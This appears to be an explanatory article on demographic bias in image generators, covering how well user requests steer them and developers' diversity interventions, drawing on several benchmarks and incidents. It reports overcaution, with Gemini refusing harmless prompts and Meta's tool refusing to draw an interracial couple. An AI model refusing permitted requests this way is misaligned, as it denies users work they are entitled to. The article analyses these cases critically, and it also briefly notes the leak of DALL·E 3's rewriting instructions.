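Pictures of criminals could mislead even if they match accurate statistics, because viewers may confuse a group's share of offenders with the share of the group who offend. Suppose 1% of a population has a conviction, and a minority that makes up 10% of the population accounts for 30% of those convicted. Then 97% of the minority have no conviction. A faithful set of pictures would show three minority faces in every ten criminals, but it would not show how few of the minority have a conviction. The same confusion is possible with nurses,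 but being mistaken for a nurse does little harm. A developer who matches base rates for nurses but not for criminals therefore needs a reason other than fidelity, such as the harm that an accurate pattern can do to the people it depicts.

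## Can users change the default by asking?

Users can ask a generator to depart from its default in two ways. An *attribute request* specifies a trait of the person shown, as in "a male nurse". A *mix request* asks for variety without specifying the traits, as in "a varied group of nurses". One picture is enough to check whether the generator followed an attribute request, but checking a mix request usually takes several, because a picture of one nurse can't show variety.

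### How IRIS scores an attribute request

IRIS tests each generator against its own defaults. Zhao and colleagues find the ten combinations of occupation and demographic attributes that a generator draws most often from neutral prompts. "Stereotypical" therefore means typical of that generator, regardless of what people think of the job. For each combination, the researchers write one prompt that asks for it, such as a young, light-skinned, female gymnast, and five that change it, for example by asking for a male gymnast. Ten generators made about 60,000 pictures, roughly 100 per prompt.

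A classifier then checks whether each person has the requested attributes. The share of pictures that pass is the success rate, *G*. Automatic tools also score the quality of each picture, *Q*, and its match to the prompt, *S*. With *s* for stereotypical and *c* for counter-stereotypical prompts, the penalties are

drop in success = max(0, *G*ₛ − *G*꜀),

drop in quality = max(0, *Q*ₛ − *Q*꜀),

drop in match = max(0, *S*ₛ − *S*꜀).

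IRIS uses two quality scores and two match scores, and it gives each generator five penalties. The final score is the square root of the sum of the squared penalties.

If counter-stereotypical pictures are better, the difference is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. This keeps zero as the ideal value, prevents a gain in quality from offsetting a refusal to draw the requested person, and avoids counting an improvement as a fault when the difference is squared. But a generator whose pictures improve greatly scores the same as one whose pictures don't change.

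Replacing gains with zero leaves little in the combined score except the drop in success. For eight of the ten generators, the distance exceeds that drop by less than 0.005, so the score mostly measures how well a generator follows requests rather than picture quality.

The drop in success is also hard to interpret without the two success rates, because it measures only the difference between them. A fall from 95% to 88% and a fall from 20% to 13% both give a drop of 0.07. In the extreme case, a generator that drew every group equally often whatever the prompt asked for would fail equally often with both kinds of prompt. Its drop would be zero, even though users couldn't steer it at all.

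### Better pictures, more often of the wrong person

Success rates fell for all ten generators when the prompt went against the default, but quality and match to the prompt usually rose.

| Generator | Drop in success rate (points) | Quality scores that rose | Match scores that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o | 7 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Janus-Pro | 20 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| VILA-U | 26 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
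| Bagel | 33 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Show-o | 44 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 45 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 48 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 48 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Harmon | 53 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| LlamaGen | 55 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Of the 40 quality and match scores, 31 improved. Zhao and colleagues call this a "counter-stereotype reward" and suggest using such prompts deliberately to get better pictures. The table gives only the direction of each change, so a trivial gain counts as much as a large one. The averages also seem to include pictures that show the wrong person. A generator asked for a male gymnast could raise its quality score by producing a beautiful picture of a woman. Match to the prompt rose in 15 of 20 comparisons even though success fell in every comparison, which suggests that the match scores respond weakly to the demographic words.

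They attribute the reward to more "deliberative" processing, triggered by an unusual request. As evidence, they examined the numbers that two of the models, BLIP3-o and Janus-Pro, pass to the part that draws the picture. In BLIP3-o, these numbers were slightly larger for counter-stereotypical prompts in eight of ten occupations and spread over more dimensions in seven. But they compared repeated runs of one stereotypical prompt with a set of different counter-stereotypical prompts. Numbers from different prompts should spread out more than numbers from repeats of the same prompt, even without deliberation.

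The five penalties also do not behave like measures of one thing. Zhao and colleagues checked this with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of internal consistency:

*α* = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (1 − sum of the separate variances / variance of the total),

where *n* is the number of measures. If the measures are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances and *α* is 0. If they rise and fall together perfectly, on the same scale, it is 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, and steerability in image generation scored 0.20. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "willingness", meaning whether the requested person appears, differs from "ability", meaning how good the picture is.

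That seems plausible, since a generator can draw a male nurse well even if it rarely draws one. The low figure may also be partly an artifact. If *α* was calculated after the gains were replaced with zeros, most of the quality and match penalties were zero, which left little variation for the measures to share and could have lowered *α*. Either way, someone choosing a generator would learn more from the separate results than from the combined score.

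### When the request contradicts a strong default

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the strength of a default affects how well a request works. Each scene had one prompt that left an attribute open, one that requested the stereotypical attribute, and one that requested its opposite. For "A mover helping with relocation", the explicit versions specified a man or a woman. In the main test, Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, generated three pictures per prompt, and another AI model judged which attribute each picture showed.

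| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Stereotypical requests that succeeded | Counter-stereotypical requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two of three | 80.9% | about 53% |
| All three | 97.3% | 54% |

The gap grows as the default gets stronger, mainly because requests that agree with the default succeed more often. Counter-stereotypical requests do no worse with a strong default than with a weak one. The low figures in the top row probably reflect attributes that are hard to show in a picture. When counter-stereotypical requests fail, however, the picture is more likely to show the stereotype if the default is strong. The stereotype appeared in only 2.8% of all pictures for these requests when there was no default, and in 31.0% with the strongest default. Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture sampled when asked for a woman mover.

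Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) did worse. Its gap reached 58.6 points where its default was strongest, so at most about 41% of counter-stereotypical requests could have succeeded there.

These rates apply to the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705 candidates, that Dai and colleagues selected because Qwen-Image's neutral pictures leaned toward a stereotype. Many of the contrasts aren't demographic, such as whether an army commander looks intimidating or kind. But the difficulty extends beyond vague traits to gender. For the 370 gender scenes, one judge found that the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical requests both succeeded in 53% of paired attempts, and a second judge found 44%.

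Naming an attribute in the prompt can still help. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) observed that image generators tend to do better when the prompt states a demographic attribute, as "firewoman" does, than when they must infer it from a word such as "pope". In IMPLICIT-Bench, Qwen-Image showed the counter-stereotypical attribute in 5% of pictures when the prompt was neutral and in 48% when the prompt requested it, so about half of the requests failed.

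Newer commercial models may respond better to explicit requests because they follow prompts more closely. When Dai and colleagues gave the neutral prompts to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, the pictures matched the described scene 99.6% and 98.2% of the time, compared with 87.5% for Qwen-Image. However, the study did not test explicit requests on these two models, and their defaults were about as stereotyped as those of the open models. Nano Banana 2 also returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral prompts, mostly in scenes involving race, religion or profession.

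### Two people in one picture

The best-known failures involved pictures of two people. In 2023, the Oxford social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and his colleagues tried to reverse a cliché of charity photography by asking Midjourney 5.1 for Black African doctors treating white children. The children were almost always Black, and the doctor was white in 22 of more than 350 pictures, according to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023). Alenichev and his colleagues described the results in a commentary in *The Lancet Global Health*.

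Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and white suffering children separately, but when asked to show the doctors helping the children, it sometimes swapped their races. The Ethox Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, describes one such picture, in which a white doctor helps Black children. When researchers asked for traditional African healers helping white children, 25 of 152 pictures showed white men in beads and bold prints, and only one showed a Black healer with a white child.

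These mistakes seem to have two causes. The white men in African dress suggest that the generator attached a requested trait to the wrong person. But random mix-ups would have produced the requested scene fairly often, and it appeared only once. That and the near-total absence of white patients suggest that learned associations also played a part. Alenichev did not intend a rigorous study, and the counts are partly estimates.

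Meta's image generator had a similar problem in April 2024. VentureBeat recounts that Mia Sato of The Verge tried dozens of times to generate an image of an East Asian man with a white woman and kept getting two Asian people. Thorbecke repeated the test for CNN in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*. A request for a Black woman with a white husband produced Black couples, and one for a Black woman and her Asian friend produced two Black women. The tool refused to draw "an interracial couple", although about 19% of married opposite-sex couples in the United States were interracial in 2022.

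In each of the failed pairings that Thorbecke describes, the group named first appeared twice. A trait spreading from one figure to the other would explain this better than a general preference for white people, who were usually the ones missing. A request for a Black Jewish man and his Asian wife worked, so the problem didn't affect every mixed pairing. NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* reports that by 10 April the tool could draw an Asian man with a white woman but still failed with some prompts.

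Both cases are old and are not evidence about the current versions of these tools. IMPLICIT-Bench shows that related failures persisted in an open model from 2025, mostly in other kinds of scenes.

Users can also steer a model with reference pictures. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua asked Midjourney for elegant African men on a fashion runway and got, in his words, "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people". He then supplied about 40 reference pictures, some edited, and got the older, well-dressed models he wanted. This took far more effort than typing a prompt.

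### Asking for variety

Asking for a mix of people can go wrong even if the generator follows the request. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) compared neutral prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with prompts that also asked for diversity. They tested five occupations (athlete, CEO, nurse, software engineer and teacher) on five generators (DALL·E 3, Imagen 4.0, FLUX.1-dev, SDXL Turbo and Grok-2). Each generator made ten pictures per occupation for each type of prompt, and people labeled the pictures.

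| Result over the 25 combinations | Neutral prompts | Diversity-seeking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sets showing only men | 8 | 0 |
| Sets showing only women | 7 | 13 |
| Sets showing no white people | 5 | 11 |
| Average share of women | 52% | 75% |
| Average share of white people | 56% | 15% |

The instruction removed every all-male set and nearly doubled the number of all-female ones. Women's share moved closer to an even split in eight combinations and further from it in eight. In the other nine, the distance from an even split did not change, either because an all-female set stayed all-female or because an all-male set became all-female. Grok-2's CEOs went from 0% to 100% women. SDXL Turbo's nurses were still all women, but they went from all white to all Black.

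Sometimes the instruction had almost no effect, as when the share of women among DALL·E 3's nurses went from 30% to 29%. Such small changes are meaningless with ten pictures or fewer (29% appears to be two out of seven), though a move from none to all is hard to attribute to chance. DALL·E 3's neutral pictures were also at odds with OpenAI's own count for the same model. They showed mostly Asian people and often women, whereas OpenAI's count was 90% white and 86% male. Hidden changes to the prompt may be one reason, and they would make the "neutral" condition less neutral than it looks.

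The overshoot makes sense because each picture came from a separate request, with no record of the earlier ones. A single portrait can't contain a mix of genders, so an instruction to be diverse can only change who is likely to appear in it. If the instruction makes a woman much more likely every time, ten requests can give ten women. Raza and colleagues treat the result as overcorrection, which it is by the standard of equal representation, but each picture on its own may be a reasonable response to its prompt.

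Naming the attribute seems to work better than asking for fairness in general. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite neutral prompts to make Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotypical. When its instructions didn't identify the stereotype, the model made general changes. For example, it changed a mover to "a professional mover" in work attire. When they did, it added "regardless of gender", which any user could type. The average stereotype score (on a scale from 0 to 5) fell from 3.39 to 3.01 with the general rewrites and to 2.60 with the specific ones.

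The two kinds of rewrite lowered the share of pictures that still matched the original scene from 87.5% to 76.4% and 80.4%, respectively. A different AI judge's scores for a smaller set of the same pictures also showed less stereotyping after the specific rewrites, but no clear improvement after accounting for the pictures that no longer matched the scene.

Users can avoid the problem of separate requests by choosing the mix themselves. Someone who wants ten nurses, half of them men, can ask for a male nurse five times and a female nurse five times. The result depends on how reliably the generator follows such requests. At the rates Qwen-Image follows them where its defaults are strongest, an even split of requests would give about 64% stereotypical pictures and 27% counter-stereotypical ones, with the rest unclear. To get equal numbers, the user would have to ask for counter-stereotypical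 pictures about four-fifths of the time.

### Steering text

Language models have the same difficulty with requests for a demographic mix when each output comes from a separate conversation. For example, a general instruction to avoid bias made GPT-4, an older model, over-represent women and Black patients in medical vignettes, much as the diversity instruction led Grok-2 to draw only women in four of the five occupations.

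Asking for many outputs in a single request is more promising. The language models that wrote 24 stories at a time came close to an even gender split, but this is not a test of steering because nobody had asked them for balance. A user who wants varied characters would probably do better to ask for all of them at once or to supply a list of names and pronouns.

Requests for a specific attribute, such as gender, should be easier to satisfy in text than in images. A model asked for a story about a male nurse can use "he", while an image generator has to turn the word "male" into a face. But counting pronouns is a weak test of success, because a story can call the nurse "he" throughout and still treat him as an oddity.

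### Does steerability make the default unimportant?

If users could reliably get whatever they asked for, there would be less reason to argue about the default. Developers would not have to decide what a doctor looks like, and users who cared could decide for themselves. This argument holds up well for users who know what they need, such as a teacher preparing cases about a particular population.

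It is weaker where some requests fail more often than others. At the rates for Qwen-Image's strongest defaults, a user needs about one attempt to get the stereotype and nearly two, on average, to get the opposite. Some prompts, such as the one for a woman mover, fail every time. The extra work falls on people the default leaves out, such as a male nurse who wants a picture of someone like himself.

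The usual objection to relying on users to change the default is that most never ask. Usage data could show how often that is true, but simple arithmetic shows roughly how often users would have to ask to make a difference. Suppose a generator draws only women as nurses by default, as several open models do, and follows 54% of requests for a male nurse. Men are about 11% of US nurses. For men to make up 11% of the nurses it draws, about one in five requests for a nurse would have to specify a man.

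Users also have to notice a default before they can correct it. A user who gets one plausible picture of a female nurse has no reason to suspect that everyone else got one too. People who see the picture on a poster or a website had no chance to write the prompt. The experiments on stereotypes tested viewers, who benefit from a generator's steerability only if the person who made the picture used it.

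## What happens when developers adjust prompts for diversity?

Users rarely notice a default, so some developers change users' prompts for them. A *diversity intervention* is text that a developer adds to a prompt to widen the range of people shown. The developer can also put it in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that apply to every request. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule. If a prompt mentions a person but no gender or ethnicity, the software adds randomly chosen ones, so "a firefighter" might reach the image generator as "a South Asian woman firefighter". Alternatively, a language model reads the prompt, decides what is missing and writes a longer version. In both cases, the user usually sees the picture but not the changed prompt.

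Random insertion avoids the overshoot that a general request for diversity can cause, because the developer sets how often the software adds a term to the prompt, such as "woman" half the time. The developer can choose any proportions, including equal shares or base rates, though the generator may not follow the new prompt.

### From DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (July 2022) described an early technique for diversifying images when a prompt mentions a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked. Users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after it was applied, but OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% of users or from 8% to 96%.

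The aim was for pictures to "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". Taken literally, this is demographic fidelity with the world as the reference population. But the result OpenAI reported shows only that users noticed more variety.

With DALL·E 3, in October 2023, OpenAI placed a language model between the user and the image generator. ChatGPT turned each request into a more detailed prompt. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to specify more varied people. (OpenAI's later count found mostly men, perhaps because it used test prompts such as "a doctor" instead of whatever trial users had typed.)

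The instructions soon leaked. Willison (2023) reproduced the leak and quoted the instructions at length in *Now add a walrus*. By default, ChatGPT was to write four captions per request and specify "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person using direct terms". It was also to avoid giving everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. Because it wrote the captions together, it could vary these attributes across them.

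OpenAI exempted memes, the origins of fictional characters and people who are not visible in the picture. The passages that Willison quotes include no exemption for historical groups, only a general instruction to keep the prompt's original intent. Another rule may have made historical mistakes more likely by requiring ChatGPT to replace references to real people with generic descriptions, using "public figure" for a king and "religious figure" for a pope. These descriptions kept the person's gender but could remove clues to their time and place.

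Users could click on a picture to read its rewritten prompt. OpenAI's *What’s new with DALL·E-3?* told software developers who used DALL·E 3 in their own products that GPT-4 rewrote every prompt and that they could not switch this off, though they could add instructions for the rewriter. Outside audits of DALL·E 3 therefore usually tested a language model and an image generator together. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 from its cloud service on 4 March 2026, according to the company's *Prompt transformation*.

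OpenAI acknowledged several side effects. In one example, a Filipino man and a young white woman appeared among the potato citizens in a scene of tiny potato kings. In another, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. Attributes could also spread from one person to another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian, the violinist beside him tended to look Asian too, but this didn't happen when the guitarist was described as African.

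The version that OpenAI launched was not the most effective one it had tested. On an internal test of how well the system rewrote prompts, tuning the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI left out the second step because of its effects on speed, performance and user experience. (It cautions that these scores are meaningful only relative to each other.)

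OpenAI's stated target also changed. In 2023, it warned that its choices might not match the demographics of any particular culture or region. By 2025, it said it eventually wanted defaults that better fit each user's location. It also planned to add more diverse examples to the model's later training, which would make the default depend less on rewritten prompts.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google stopped offering pictures of people in its Gemini app three weeks after introducing the feature. According to *Beyond Overcorrection*, the pictures that drew criticism included racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, and female popes. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had built the feature on its image model Imagen 2 and tuned it to show a range of people because its users live all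 over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for instance, probably does not want to see only one ethnicity.

Raghavan named two causes. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts. He added that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group, and that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

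The two faults need different fixes. Exempting historical prompts from diversity adjustments would stop Gemini from drawing female popes, but it would not fix the failure of steerability that occurred when a user named an ethnicity and Gemini refused.

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. Google may have rewritten prompts, as OpenAI did, or changed the model itself. The episode is therefore good evidence that a diversity measure can be too broad, but weaker evidence about prompt rewriting.

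Google promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it. In August 2024, it announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers and in English. It mentioned technical improvements and better evaluation sets but gave no demographic results.

The episode also became a political issue in the United States. The technical problem behind it is that a prompt can contain no demographic words and still determine who belongs in the picture. Neither "a pope" nor "a doctor" states a gender, so a rule that only checks for missing demographic words will treat the two alike, even though "a pope" implies a man.

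### How much historical accuracy is lost

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* with a benchmark called DoFaiR. Each of its 756 cases (600 about race and 156 about gender) pairs a historical event with a type of participant. GPT-4o proposed the events and participants, then used passages retrieved from Wikipedia to label which groups took part and which was the largest. Two people checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

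The researchers asked two older models, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, to show the faces of representative participants. They then repeated each request with one of two interventions from earlier research. They either asked for people "from diverse racial groups" or added the condition that anyone could be such a participant, regardless of race or skin color. For the gender cases, the wording referred to gender instead.

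A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups or two genders. For each picture, Wan and colleagues calculated

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / all groups.

The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race. An accuracy of 65% means a picture is wrong about roughly two and a half of the seven groups. "Extra groups" is the average number of racial groups in a picture minus the number that actually took part.

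| Prompt | Accuracy, "diverse" wording | Accuracy, "irrespective" wording | Extra groups, "diverse" wording | Extra groups, "irrespective" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 64.9% | 64.9% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Intervention alone | 56.6% | 56.4% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| With facts a language model recalled | 66.1% | 60.9% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| With facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

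Both interventions lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by more than eight percentage points. Stable Diffusion's accuracy started at a similar level, 63.7%, and fell by three to five points.

DALL·E 3 showed too many groups even without an intervention, possibly because the researchers used OpenAI's programming interface, where GPT-4 was already rewriting prompts. Their plain request may therefore have included a hidden intervention, in which case the comparison understates how much the intervention worsens the results. Some extra groups may also be classifier errors, since one misread face in a crowd adds a group to the count.

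Wan and colleagues report a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, which is the average of four relative increases for DALL·E 3. The two for race are 50% and 63%, and the two for gender are both above 300%, largely because the starting value for gender was small. One of the gender results also looks like a copying error, because all four of its scores are identical to Stable Diffusion's. The race results in the table are therefore more reliable.

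Making pictures more diverse often, but not always, made them less accurate. Averaged over the two interventions, 54.7% of DALL·E 3's race cases became more diverse, and 63.8% of those (about 35% of all race cases) became less accurate. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in the rest of these more diverse cases. It can improve when the original picture leaves out a group that was really there.

### Looking up the history first

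Wan and colleagues propose establishing who took part before writing the final prompt. In one version, a language model uses its training to describe the participants. In the other, software retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a language model turns them into instructions for the image generator. The Wikipedia version made images more accurate on race than they were without any intervention, and it also reduced the number of extra groups.

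The repair would probably work less well elsewhere than this result suggests. The software searched Wikipedia with the same kinds of queries that the researchers had used to label the correct answers, so it had access to much of the material on which those labels were based. It would find less information about events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

Asking a language model to reason step by step was less reliable. It recovered most of the lost accuracy for race, but for gender it reached only 70% and 72%, compared with 78% without an intervention. Wan and colleagues found that the model could correctly note that only men had taken part and then plan how to include women anyway. The intervention had asked for diversity, so the model had to both know the facts and treat them as a reason to make an exception.

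DoFaiR covers only historical events, so a system could do well on it by never diversifying anything. *Beyond Overcorrection* tests both kinds of error. Its benchmark, DivBench, has 20 prompts that leave demographics open, such as "farmer", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "samurai". The researchers generated 100 pictures per prompt and calculated two scores:

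precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown,

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that could correctly appear.

A generator that draws female popes has lower precision, and one that draws only male farmers has lower recall. Most of the nine generators, all from 2025 or earlier, had high precision and low recall. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall but more often added groups where they did not belong.

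The researchers then tried several interventions on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Inserting attributes at random increased variety but also changed prompts that should have stayed fixed. They got better results by first having a language model complete a sentence about the gender and descent of, say, a pope. The model did this several times, and a majority vote over its completions decided which attributes to vary. Rewriting the prompt on that basis gave the best precision and recall.

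This approach depends on the language model's completions reflecting facts rather than stereotypes. If the model usually completes the sentence about a CEO with "male", the vote will set the gender to male when it should have stayed open. Some of DivBench's correct answers are also debatable. It labels "president of the United States" as male because every president so far has been a man, but a user who wants a picture of a future president may not want that restriction.

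### OpenAI's test and its rule for explicit requests

In the March 2025 addendum that reported its demographic counts, OpenAI also tested for "ahistorical and unrealistic" results. The prompts described groups whose demographics should not vary, such as "the founding fathers" or "a stereotypical Indian person". The people shown had the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% of the time for 4o image generation.

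4o's images were more diverse than DALL·E 3's when the prompt left demographics open and more accurate when it did not, which suggests that 4o was better at distinguishing the two cases. A generator that nearly always draws white men would also depict the founding fathers correctly, but that can't easily explain the improvement, given 4o's more varied default.

OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning too easy to show further progress. It did not publish the number of prompts or the full list. DALL·E 3's 92% looks much better than its results on DoFaiR, but DoFaiR includes obscure events and counts every extra racial group in a picture as an error. A system that gets famous examples right may still fail on less familiar ones. OpenAI reported no such test for its September 2026 model, ChatGPT Images 2.5, so the 97% applies only to the March 2025 system.

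The test covers only prompts in which the user does not specify demographics. If the user does, OpenAI expects the model to comply "even if that means being historically inaccurate", so someone who asks for the founding fathers as Black women should get them. Under this rule, a picture that is correct when the user requests an attribute can be a mistake when the developer adds it. Gemini's racially diverse Vikings, for example, would have drawn few complaints from users who had asked for them.

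### System prompts that narrow the range

Developers also write system prompts for other purposes, such as adding detail to short requests, and these can affect demographics. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four recent open image generators that use a language model to interpret prompts with four that do not. Those with a language model matched their prompts more closely but were more skewed on average. The generators differ in many other ways, so the researchers also tested changing only the system prompt in two of them, Qwen-Image and SANA 1.5.

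The bias score is the fairness discrepancy from equal shares, rescaled to a maximum of 1 and averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The table gives results for prompts that named only an occupation.

| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Written anew for each request | 0.804 | 0.746 |

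The default system prompts increased bias by only 0.014 and 0.010. Nearly all of the skew remained after the researchers removed them, so most of it must come from elsewhere in the system. Over a larger set of prompts, however, SANA's gender bias was slightly higher without its system prompt (0.916) than with it (0.906).

A fixed instruction to be fair made both Qwen-Image and SANA more biased than they were by default. Park and colleagues conclude that the instruction has to depend on the request. In their method, FairPro, the language model identifies stereotypes that a prompt might trigger and writes a new system prompt for that request. FairPro keeps whatever the user specified, so "a male art teacher" stays male while his age and ethnicity can vary. The method increased running time by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA.

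FairPro reduced bias but left the pictures far from balanced. Over the larger set of prompts, Qwen-Image's gender bias score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. Park and colleagues used three gender categories. If the third was empty, those scores correspond to splits of about 95 to 5 and 87 to 13. The age bias score hardly changed, from 0.978 to 0.958. On the occupation prompts, the score for how well images matched the prompt stayed at 0.277 for Qwen-Image but fell from 0.275 to 0.262 for SANA, whose bias fell more.

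The study also found that when a prompt specified one attribute, the others became more skewed. The prompt "a female civil engineer", for example, often produced white women with blonde hair. A developer who inserts only gender into prompts could therefore get more women but less ethnic variety.

### Changing the computation instead of the prompt

Developers can also leave the prompt unchanged and adjust the image generator's internal values while it generates an image. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, two open models from 2024. Both models process the prompt and the unfinished image together through many layers in sequence.

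The researchers first looked for the layers that control gender and race. They ran the model twice from the same random noise, with prompts that differed only in the attribute, such as a male and a female version of one occupation. They copied the output of one layer from the second run into the first and measured how far the first picture moved toward the second. A few layers had much more influence than the others, and in FLUX.1-dev these were layers 2, 18, 26 and 54.

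For each of these layers, the researchers trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts the picture toward a chosen group. If *h* is the layer's output for the picture, *c* the vector and α the strength of the push, the new output is

*h*′ = *h* + α*c*,

which the software then rescales to the original length of *h* to limit damage to the picture. It does this only during the first 30% of the drawing process, when broad features take shape. A developer sets the proportions by choosing which vector to apply and how often.

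Chen and colleagues compared FairFlow with several other methods, including Fair Diffusion, which they ran as a method that adds instructions to the prompt, and *FairImagen* (2025), which changes the numerical form of the prompt before drawing begins. They used 100 occupations with six pictures each. Balance is 0 when only one group appears and 1 when all groups have equal shares. Higher is better for all three measures. The scores are averaged over separate tests for gender, race and the two combined.

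| Model and method | Balance | Match to prompt | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unchanged | 0.128 | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Fair Diffusion | 0.344 | 0.680 | 0.741 |
| FLUX.1-dev, FairImagen | 0.223 | 0.705 | 0.728 |
| FLUX.1-dev, FairFlow | 0.548 | 0.698 | 0.721 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unchanged | 0.148 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion | 0.523 | 0.574 | 0.488 |
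| Stable Diffusion 3, FairImagen | 0.188 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow | 0.582 | 0.693 | 0.715 |

FairFlow improved balance the most on both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. Prompt matching fell by 2% on each model, while picture quality fell by 2% on FLUX.1-dev and 5% on Stable Diffusion 3. Fair Diffusion came close to the same balance on Stable Diffusion 3, but picture quality fell by about a third. On that model, FairFlow added 0.056 seconds per picture, compared with six seconds for Fair Diffusion.

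For gender alone, FairFlow scored 0.60 on both models, which is closer to balance than it looks. If the researchers scored each prompt separately, as they probably did, a generator that chose each person's gender by a fair coin toss would average only about 0.69, because six pictures often split unevenly by chance.

Picture quality fell more when FairFlow adjusted gender and race together, dropping by about 11% on Stable Diffusion 3. Strengthening the adjustment with a larger α lowered quality further and reduced balance on the combined test from 0.494 to 0.336.

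The choice of layers also mattered less than the researchers' explanation suggests. On Stable Diffusion 3, steering randomly chosen layers gave 65% to 72% of FairFlow's gain in balance, with slightly better picture quality. The selected layers seem to have more control over demographics, but many other layers also have some.

Steering the computation does not solve the problem that Google had with Gemini. A vector that makes half of all doctors women could also make half of all popes women, unless some other part of the system decides when to apply it. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust the vector's strength for prompts where facts matter, but they did not test historical prompts. *FairImagen* did, using historically male roles such as blacksmith. Most of the models tested still drew mainly men, but the paper's own method and a prompt-based method both drew more women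 than the historical facts supported.

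## Can one system meet all three standards?

For most occupations, no default can meet both equal representation and demographic fidelity, because the two standards set different targets for the same pictures. Women were 87.8% of US registered nurses in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*; IRIS, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, uses 89.1%. Fidelity therefore requires about 88 women in 100 pictures of nurses, while equal representation requires 50.

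Whatever share *q* a generator produces, its distances from the two targets add up to at least the distance between them:

|*q* − *u*| + |*q* − *b*| ≥ |*u* − *b*|.

This follows from the triangle inequality. For nurses, *u* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.878, so the sum of the distances to them can't fall below 0.378. Any share of women between 50% and 87.8% gives exactly that sum, so moving the share closer to one standard moves it the same amount away from the other.

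Outside the range, the two targets do not conflict. A generator that draws only women as nurses is 0.5 from equal representation and 0.122 from fidelity, a sum of 0.622. Drawing more men would bring it closer to both targets until men made up 12.2% of its nurses.

Real generators fall on both sides of that point. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025) generated pictures for the prompt "The face of a nurse" under many settings and reported gender entropy. The table converts that entropy into the share of the rarer gender, assumed to be men. DeCoDi is a method for steering SDXL away from a stereotype.

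| Setting | Gender entropy | Men | Distance from equal | Distance from real | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev, default | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, default | 0.06 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| FLUX-dev, higher guidance | 0.242 | 4% | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| SDXL with DeCoDi, weakest | 0.366 | 7% | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| SDXL with DeCoDi, medium | 0.701 | 19% | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
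| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Fair Diffusion | 0.946 | 36% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| SDXL with DeCoDi, most balanced | 0.999 | 48% | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

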